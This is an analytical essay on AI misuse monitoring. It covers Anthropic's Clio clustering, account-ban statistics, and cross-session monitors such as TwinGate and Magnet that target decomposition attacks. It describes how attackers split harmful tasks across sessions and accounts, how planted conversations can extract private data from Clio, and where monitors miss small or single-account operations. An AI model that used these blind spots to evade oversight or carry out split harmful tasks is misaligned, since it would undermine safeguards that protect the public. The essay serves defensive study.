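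In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. It also reported posts from AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

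Fable 5 had customers before Anthropic disabled it on June 12, which weakens Xian's argument. Still, the critics were right to ask for evidence. Moonshot could have run thousands of fake accounts without using Fable 5's answers to train K3, and account records alone could not show what a model was trained on.

The US agencies repeated the claim about K3 in September. Their advisory partly supports Anthropic, since it also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and names another company, StepFun. But it is not fully independent. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), some passages rely on industry disclosures of large proxy networks, and the advisory repeats the detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. The advisory also gets at least one part of the timeline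 wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses its February disclosure of the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commentators also questioned Anthropic's standing to complain because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it used pirated books, though that history has no bearing on who controlled the accounts. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic publishes totals without the underlying account records, so no outsider can repeat the count. The evidence that large groups of accounts worked together is strong, especially where traffic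 moved after a ban. The attribution to particular companies is plausible but rests on metadata that the public cannot examine, and the exact totals deserve the least confidence.

### The cost of a wrong link

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation, instead of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole network. This makes it harder for an operation to continue through its remaining accounts, but if the provider mistakenly links many accounts that don't belong to the operation, their owners lose access too. Some correctly linked accounts have innocent owners. Resellers use stolen API keys (the codes that let a program charge its requests to an account), so a business may lose its service because a thief used its account.

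The only broad figures on enforcement come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of overturned bans equaled about 11% of the number of appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans.

Reading the 0.4% as an error rate assumes that everyone Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and that it decided each appeal correctly. Many people probably never appeal, because they don't know that they can or find it easier to open an account elsewhere. The 11% isn't an error rate for all bans either, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of disposable accounts. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number could be well below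 that, but the published figures don't rule out a higher one.

Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of its own decisions in six months, but the figures don't show how many of those involved account linkage. The total number of bans includes those for breaches of the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason. Even 25,000 distillation accounts would make up only about 0.2% of that total. Some of the appeals may concern bans from before January, so the three figures may not describe the same accounts.

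The appeal figures also can't show how accurate the detection system is overall. An outsider can't calculate its false positive rate without knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic examined and left alone, or calculate how much misuse it misses without knowing about the harmful accounts Anthropic never banned. An independent review of a random sample of accounts, including some that Anthropic did not ban, would be much more informative than the appeal figures.

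A provider can reduce the harm from mistakes by choosing a milder response than an immediate ban. Anthropic asks the users of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and bans the accounts of those who fail. An innocent customer who can pass the check loses some time and privacy but keeps the account.

The US agencies recommend responding to suspected distillation by instead making the model's answers subtly less useful, without telling the account holder. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to notice the change and switch accounts. But SecureWorld points out that a legitimate high-volume customer, or a researcher running a benchmark, can look much like a distiller. Either would get worse answers without knowing why, and would have no reason to appeal. A provider that relied on this method could therefore have a very low rate of overturned bans while giving many honest customers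 worse answers.

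## Finding patterns in stored conversations

A provider can look for misuse by sorting a large sample of stored conversations into groups with similar content and checking for groups that seem odd. Linking accounts usually starts from an account that already looks suspicious, but with this method the provider doesn't need to know in advance which accounts, or even which kind of misuse, to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. Similar tools for sorting large collections of text already existed, but the paper is unusually detailed about using one to find misuse of an AI model.

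### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in six steps. Suppose a user in the sample wants search keywords for a mattress shop.

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details, so its answer might be "the user asked for search keywords for a mattress shop".
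2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It picks *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
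5. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
6. A model audits each remaining description for private details, on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one), and Clio removes those that fail.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad heading such as "Writing" to a narrow cluster about formulaic text for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so expense is hardly an obstacle. Clio runs after the model has answered, so its results can lead to a ban but come too late for a refusal. Refusing would require clustering fast enough to judge each request as it arrives.

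### Testing accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful or inappropriate topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations less realistic.

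Each topic in the test had about a thousand conversations on average. A real misuse operation might account for a few conversations in a million, so the test shows that Clio sorts common topics well but provides little evidence of whether it finds rare misuse.

To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original texts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a separate set of examples with known answers. But Clio uses the same auditor to filter its output, so any kind of leak the auditor misses would get through the filter and also be missing from the test results.

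Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found such a blind spot. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. Their simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make Clio reveal the target's disease. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker extracted a disease for 17 of 100 targets and was right every time. An informed guess would have been right for about four of those 17. In a further test, the auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that age, gender and illness were generic details.

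The attack became much less effective as the amount of data grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against 26% of targets when there were 1,000 chats, but only 2% when there were 100,000. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that it would be far too difficult for the reward, because an outsider would not know when the company was taking its sample and most planted conversations would not end up in it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so more people know about a study and have a motive to interfere with it.

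Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports a more reassuring test, in which a group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The group worked only from the published clusters, so its result doesn't rule out identifying users by planting conversations. Together, the tests suggest that tracing a research cluster to a person is hard in practice, but that the difficulty depends more on the volume of conversations than on the auditor.

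### What clustering catches

Clio exposed several cases of coordinated abuse in its first year. In one, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that checked one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), dates the discovery of this spam network to late September.

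Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure. Each conversation broke the rules on its own, but Anthropic says it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation and removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed the formats that several of the groups used, but Clio could still group the conversations because their meanings were similar.

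All these operations produced large numbers of similar conversations. Clio is much less suited to detecting task decomposition, because the separate requests that an investigator would need to see together differ in content and probably land in different clusters.

Another Anthropic method keeps one user's activity together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model summarises each interaction, then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. For example, a user who has Claude click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but a report on thousands of them could reveal the difference. The report could also bring together the parts of a task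 that a user split into separate requests, as long as they all came from one account.

Human reviewers judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether an interaction was harmful. But apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was some advertising spam, so their experience is little evidence of how well the method would handle a serious operation.

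*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic was using both methods, along with investigators who compare unusual account activity with normal patterns and outside reports. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups design studies with it. When a study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

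Annamalai and colleagues describe related systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's system removes personal details, sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance, and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users. Fixed categories are easier to count, but they can't reveal misuse that nobody thought to list. The three companies used these systems to study how people use their assistants. Annamalai and colleagues do not say whether the companies also use them to find abuse.

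### What a minimum cluster size hides

If only three people in a sample ask about a rare disease in a small town, a cluster of their conversations could nearly identify them. Clio prevents this by dropping clusters below a minimum size. Because the rule depends only on size, it would also drop a cluster of three people planning an attack.

Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimum, but Willison (2024), in *Clio*, reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. Sampling makes clusters more likely to fall below the minimum. Suppose a provider samples 1% of its conversations and requires 50 accounts per cluster. An operation with 1,000 accounts and one conversation on each would have about ten accounts in the sample, so Clio would drop the cluster even if it had isolated the operation perfectly.

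Counting accounts as well as conversations also hides operations run from a single account. The French advertising agency behind the invented news sites used one Claude account, so it would count as one user no matter how many of its conversations were in a sample.

After the Imperial College test, Anthropic said it planned to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. That should protect users better, but it will also make the published clusters less useful for spotting small operations.

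Anthropic avoids part of this conflict by running Clio differently when it searches for misuse. Safety runs have no minimum cluster size and skip the final privacy audit. Rare misuse can still go unnoticed because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one may be grouped with ordinary conversations that resemble it. The model that describes a cluster reads 50 random summaries from it. If five of the cluster's 1,000 conversations are dangerous, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 23%. Even if it does, the model still has to write a description that fits most of the cluster.

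More clusters would make each one smaller and rare misuse more likely to stand out, but analysts would have more descriptions to read. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of *k*, the number of clusters, secret because those values would indicate how large a coordinated operation must be to form a distinct cluster. They also say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A single-session monitor is better suited to that.

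### What 832 banned accounts can teach

Case reports describe a few operations in detail but can't show which features are unusual. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

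Across the 832 accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Someone who had studied only the espionage campaign might take its wide range of techniques as a warning sign. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to skill, since the least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20.

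The type of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a compromised network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of this gap may arise because the score itself includes impact. According to Guru and colleagues, the espionage campaign stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help, which ATT&CK doesn't yet classify as a technique.

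The share of the accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations.

But the study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the higher-risk share could rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose each half of the year has 600 low-risk attackers and 300 higher-risk ones. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each group, or 120 and 60 accounts, so 33% of the caught accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it gets better at recognising dangerous behaviour and catches 50% of the higher-risk group, but still 20% of the low-risk group. It now catches 120 low-risk and 150 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share is 56%.

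The odds that a caught account is higher-risk equal the true odds among all attackers, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate for higher-risk accounts to the rate for low-risk ones. In the study, the odds among caught accounts rose by a factor of about 2.5. If Anthropic's detection changed so that this ratio grew by a factor of 1.5, the true odds rose by a factor of only about 1.7. The study doesn't measure the detection rates, so no one can tell how much of the increase is real. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A real shift is also plausible, since models became much more capable during that year.

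The researchers also chose only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Of the 832 accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code. That share may be high partly because an agent's record of commands and results is easier to match to a catalogue of techniques than a short chat is. The study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing has even weaker support, because a hand-picked subset of bans can't show how many attackers there are.

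This selection effect could get stronger. Anthropic is expanding its detection systems to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. If it repeats the study next year, more of the caught accounts will probably show those techniques even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

A study of banned accounts also can't show how an attacker differs from a legitimate security tester, because it has no comparison group of harmless users. Clio's random samples include such users. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with the flags from its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, errors that investigators who looked only at confirmed abuse would not have noticed.

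Anthropic advises against using Clio's clusters to estimate how common a harm is, even when the conversations are a random sample. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a title can sound worse than most of the conversations in its cluster. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

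### The surveillance objection

People ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and Clio analyses such conversations even when there is no reason to suspect the people who wrote them. A critic can fairly call this surveillance. Customers cannot see which cluster their conversations were put in or dispute the result, and a company could use a system built to find spam for other purposes. Tamkin and colleagues list inappropriate monitoring and a loss of user trust among the risks. Their discussions with civil society experts also covered government access to the data.

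Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 US elections partly supports the objection. The company had Claude select conversations that related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and ran Clio on them. Reviewers examined the clusters and, in some cases, individual conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Campaigning broke Anthropic's rules, but it is an ordinary part of democratic politics, and the search had started from a political topic rather than any sign of abuse.

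Analysts who use Clio for research largely see only summaries of large groups. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that these employees have no access to the conversations themselves. It also says that results from the safety version "can be linked back to individual accounts", and a small number of authorised staff can then read conversations from a suspicious cluster. The fall in private information from 10% to none came from a test with all of Clio's protections in place, so it doesn't apply to safety runs.

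Summaries can also be sensitive without naming anyone. Clio's auditor checks only whether a description identifies someone, and its instructions give the top privacy score to an example about a user's severe suicidal thoughts. That score is reasonable if no one can trace the description to a person, but if staff can link the cluster to accounts, the description reveals something very private about particular customers. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem in its other monitoring system, where summaries of users' activity have the same access restrictions as the original text.

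A provider can't remove a spam network without learning which accounts belong to it, so enforcement will always need a way to trace a cluster back to accounts. Anthropic has better defences than the claim that analysts see only summaries. Clusters can direct reviewers to a small number of suspicious conversations, few employees have access, and at least as of 2024 the company did not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. It also disclosed the system voluntarily. The system is still surveillance, but these are good reasons to think it is restrained.

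Outsiders can check little of this. The Imperial College group tested research clusters but not the safety version. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many conversations reviewers opened after a safety run, or how many of those belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Those two numbers would help outsiders judge the harm to users more than another test of the research version would.

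## Combining evidence across sessions in real time

Clustering stored conversations, as Clio does, can expose an operation after the model has answered. But to refuse a request because of what happened in other sessions, a provider has to find the relevant evidence within moments. It can't reread all its traffic for each request, so it has to decide in advance what to remember and how to look it up. One design groups similar requests from all users. Another, called Magnet, keeps a list of what each user has obtained.

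### Remembering one user's most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, June 2025) tested a simple kind of memory. It used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that a safety-trained model had refused and that weak models could not reliably answer. Asking GPT-5 the questions directly produced the right answer about 1% of the time. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to about 50%.

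The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, scored 0.60 when it classified the split questions one at a time, and 0.76 after further training on examples of the same attack.

They then gave the detector a memory that stored up to 30 of the prompts that had looked most suspicious from each simulated user. A model read these prompts together before deciding whether the user was harmful. This raised Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. The memory was evidently more useful to a model that could reason about how the prompts fitted together.

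Even with the memory, false positives rose considerably when only a small share of a user's prompts were harmful. The method also depended on the provider knowing which sessions belonged to the same user.

### Matching each request to a cluster

The online monitor that Brown and colleagues described in May 2026 doesn't need to know who sent a request. Sessions from all accounts share one memory, organised by similarity. For each new request, the monitor does the following:

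1. A standard single-session monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and picks the closest. If even the closest is too far away, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster, and the centre shifts slightly towards it.
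4. The cluster stores the text and its score, drops exact duplicates and keeps the most suspicious items at the top.
5. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious items and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes through.

The matching rule in step 3 is

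*j*′ = arg max ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩, for *j* = 1, 2, …, *M*.

Here *e* is the embedding of the new request, *c*ⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*, *M* is the number of clusters, and ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the two lists of numbers. "Arg max" means the value of *j* that makes the dot product largest, so *j*′ is the closest cluster.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the new request's embedding was (0.6, 0.8). Three clusters have centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The request's dot products with these centres are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96, so the third cluster is closest. The request would join that cluster if the threshold were 0.9, but would start a new one if it were 0.97. A low threshold mixes unrelated requests together, while a high one scatters related requests over many small clusters.

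This rule takes little compute because the monitor compares each request with cluster centres instead of with every earlier conversation. Suppose a provider has a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 numbers. Comparing a request with every centre takes 5 million multiplications, while comparing it with every stored conversation would take a billion. Reclustering everything by comparing all pairs would take about a thousand trillion, a number that grows with the square of the number of conversations. Clio's k-means method avoids comparing all pairs, but a single pass over the stored conversations would still take 5 trillion multiplications, a million times as many as comparing one request with the centres.

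Clustering reduces the monitor's work only if there are far fewer clusters than conversations, because the computation for matching and the memory the monitor needs both grow in proportion to the number of clusters. To keep that number down, the monitor merges clusters when the same conversations keep matching more than one of them.

Running the second language model takes far more computation than a few million multiplications, so the monitor has to call it rarely. A request that scores high, but not high enough to be refused, triggers a call by itself. A cluster triggers one when it holds at least *k* items above a minimum score and its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total. For example, if *k* is 3, the minimum is 0.3 and the total is 1.2, then three sessions that scored 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 add up to 1.35. The second model would read them together, even though none looked alarming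 individually.

The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because a prompt mentions software vulnerabilities. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. Most of it fell on the rest, which the second model had to read.

### Tests on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b received a hard cybersecurity exercise and gave narrow pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall aim. Gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises alone, but about 37% with this help. The researchers hid the resulting sessions among harmless ones from coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false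 positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online, several settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Best single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |

A provider can catch more campaigns by accepting more false positives. At 100 to 1, the online monitor caught 85% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 4.30%, while the single-session monitor needed a rate of 9.01% to catch as many. The online monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful turns instead of 37.2 by the researchers' measure.

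These are real improvements, but the experiment was small. The researchers used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic, so the gap between 55% and 65.8% is five or six tasks. They report that the advantage shrinks when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the results at 100 to 1 are likely optimistic. But the monitor used GPT-4.1 mini for every judgement, and a stronger model might do better.

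Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, and they could see all of its scores and clusters. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several clusters at once. They also found that ambiguous items stayed in memory too long and caused false positives, so the researchers ranked the stored items by how suspicious they were.

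The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), because people reused variations of the same attempt across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while a longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point.

### Similar topics and shared goals

The online monitor works only if the pieces of an operation have similar embeddings, and ordinary embeddings mainly reflect the topic of a text. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless robotics project, whose builder might ask separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. All three serve one goal, but an ordinary embedding may place the battery question nearer to another user's question about batteries than to the builder's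 question about motors.

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to place questions with the same goal close together. For each question in a test set, the ten nearest others included, on average, 77% of the questions with the same goal. The best ordinary embedding, from a model more than 25 times as large, retrieved 72%.

In a harder test, the researchers mixed the questions with 50,000 real user queries. Their model's top match shared the original question's goal 96% of the time. For each question, they then added five queries that looked similar but had a different goal, and the figure fell to 77%. Unrelated queries reduced accuracy much less than these look-alikes did. This may help explain why the online monitor did worse with more harmless traffic, since a larger background would contain more look-alikes. Harmful questions were also harder to match. When the collection included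 both look-alikes and other competing tasks, the five embedding models the researchers compared found a correct top match for only 51% to 62% of harmful questions, against 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change and applies it to live requests. It trains one embedding model to place pieces of the same malicious goal close together and harmless requests away from them. A second, unmodified embedding model checks whether a new request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, the system reuses the earlier verdict, so that it doesn't flag a common harmless question just because many people ask it. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if any earlier request lies close enough to it in the first model's embedding space. The system uses no account data and doesn't call a language model to reason about the evidence.

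TwinGate blocked at least one of the split requests for more than 76% of malicious goals, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On one subset of the test data, the first block came at the attacker's 2.65th request on average, so the attacker had typically received one or two answers by then. When Sun and colleagues required three earlier matches instead of one, the share of goals caught fell from 77% to 51%. The same models generated both the split requests in these tests and the training examples, so TwinGate may do worse against people who split their goals differently.

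Giving a capable model the entire record may not solve the matching problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that read the full log with one that judged each session separately. Both lost about half their recall when the tests moved to attacks that were visible only across sessions. The full logs fitted easily within the amount of text the model could read, so it had the evidence but failed to pick it out. A model that received only the 50 most informative fragments kept its recall. Because the test used only Claude models and 54 scenarios in each set, it is modest evidence that selecting what a model reads can matter more than letting it read everything.

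### Magnet's list of capabilities

Magnet, which Isak and Dressman presented in August 2026, records what the user has obtained rather than how suspicious a request looks. Experts first choose a kind of misuse and list the capabilities it requires, such as a particular document or piece of code. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers, but not the user's explanations, and marks each capability as 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. Ignoring the explanations makes sense because a user can claim any purpose.

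Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a capability that appears in any session appears in the combined record. It flags the user when that record contains a fixed fraction of the capabilities required for any listed misuse. For example, if misuse X requires A, B, C and D, and the threshold is three quarters, Magnet flags anyone whose record contains three of the four.

| Session | What the user obtained | Bits for A, B, C, D | Combined record |
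|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1000 | 1000 |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 0000 | 1000 |
| 3 | B | 0100 | 1100 |
| 4 | A again | 1000 | 1100 |
| 5 | D | 0001 | 1101 |

Magnet flags the user after session 5, although no session produced more than one item. The fourth session changes nothing because the user already had A. An analyst can see that Magnet raised the flag because the user has three of the four components of X, which is easier to explain than a cluster of vaguely suspicious conversations.

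Isak and Dressman tested how much an attacker gains by dividing up a harmful task. They gave nine models two such tasks in three ways, with 20 attempts for each combination, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the required components. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the subtasks, 26% when the subtasks came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. The models also refused less often. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase.

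The researchers then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used the same language model and the same lists of capabilities, so the differences in their results come mainly from how they combined the evidence. The compression detector keeps only the most informative messages, following Azarafrooz's approach. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

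| Detector | What it combines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Nothing; it judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | Capabilities from all sessions | About 95%, calculated from the other figures | 75.0% | 84.0% |

If half of the scenarios were harmful, the per-session detector caught about 75 of the 168 harmful ones, the compression detector 121 and Magnet 126. This is good evidence that some memory across sessions helps, but weak evidence that Magnet's bits are better than a well-chosen selection of messages.

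Magnet has narrower uses than the online monitor. It combines sessions under one user ID, so a person with two accounts has two separate records. The researchers found that Magnet's results stayed fairly stable when they added extra material to a user's history, but they did not test it against a person who divides the work between accounts. They tested only two kinds of harm. Magnet also can't detect a kind of misuse until an expert has written a list for it, whereas a cluster can form around something nobody anticipated.

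The combined record also never shrinks, which could become a problem for honest long-term customers. Suppose each of four capabilities has legitimate uses, and an honest user has an independent 2% chance of obtaining each one in any month. The chance that the user has obtained at least three of them is about 0.08% after three months and about 34% after three years. A provider could let old bits expire, but would then miss an operation that proceeds slowly enough.

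### Refusing or reviewing

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the online monitor would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The best single-session monitor, which has no memory of earlier sessions, caught fewer campaigns at the same rate. To catch 85% of campaigns, the online monitor would have to interrupt 43,000 harmless conversations per million, and the single-session monitor 90,100. Memory improves the trade-off, but not enough to justify automatic refusals across all traffic.

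Even in the simulation, many of the refusals were wrong. One stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would have interrupted about 400 harmless conversations. Even if it had also stopped all 272 harmful ones, about 60% of the conversations it interrupted would have been harmless.

Real misuse is probably much rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include about 100 harmful ones. A monitor that stopped all of them but had a 1.47% false positive rate would make 147 wrong refusals for each correct one. For half its refusals to be correct, that rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly 150 times lower.

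Magnet's precision would fall in the same way. If half of its 336 test scenarios were harmful, it wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. Among a thousand users of whom one is harmful, it would flag about 36 innocent people and have a 75% chance of flagging the harmful one. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct, compared with 95% in the test. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore fixes the false positive rate and reports how much misuse a monitor catches, instead of using F1, which depends on how common misuse is in the test.

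TwinGate's rate looks much better, at under 0.2%, or fewer than 2,000 wrong blocks per million harmless requests. But a conversation can contain many requests. If errors were independent, a 0.2% chance per request would give a 20-request conversation about a 4% chance of at least one wrong block. The two systems' published rates therefore can't show which one would disturb fewer people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies accounts that a provider can't link. As a rough standard for automatic blocking, it allows at most 1% wrong refusals among harmless requests that resemble pieces of an attack and 0.5% among other traffic.

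The wrong refusals would fall more heavily on security professionals, who do much of the same work as attackers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions to their second model that the test policy can block legitimate defensive work. With a shared memory, the provider may also unfairly refuse one customer partly because of what strangers asked. Liao and colleagues warn that a system can retrieve unrelated queries and combine them into a harmful purpose that nobody had. A customer who appealed could explain only their own request.

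Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to monitor traffic and decide what to examine, not as a complete defence. All of these systems are better used this way at their current error rates. If a flag leads to human review, a harmless customer keeps working while someone checks. The provider can also review a whole cluster together and start with the strongest evidence.

Review also has drawbacks. A provider with a million conversations a day would need about 150 reviewers working eight-hour days just to check the 14,700 false alarms, at five minutes each. Those reviewers would be reading thousands of innocent people's conversations. Review is also slower than refusal, so an attacker may have the answers before anyone looks.

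Timing also favours review in some cases, because a reviewer can wait to see what the user does next. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations and noted when each monitor first raised a flag. On split tasks, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the harmful conversations at a false positive rate of at most 10%. But the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14% to 50% of cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Refusing that early does stop an attacker, but if the user appealed, the record would contain little to justify the refusal.

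The right choice also depends on how serious the harm is. When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 1.47%, refusing automatically makes sense only if stopping one harmful conversation is worth at least 147 wrong refusals. Stopping someone from getting help with a biological weapon is plausibly worth that many, but stopping spam clearly isn't, so a provider would do better to let spam requests through, review the cluster and close the accounts afterwards.

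## Where API providers cannot see the whole pattern

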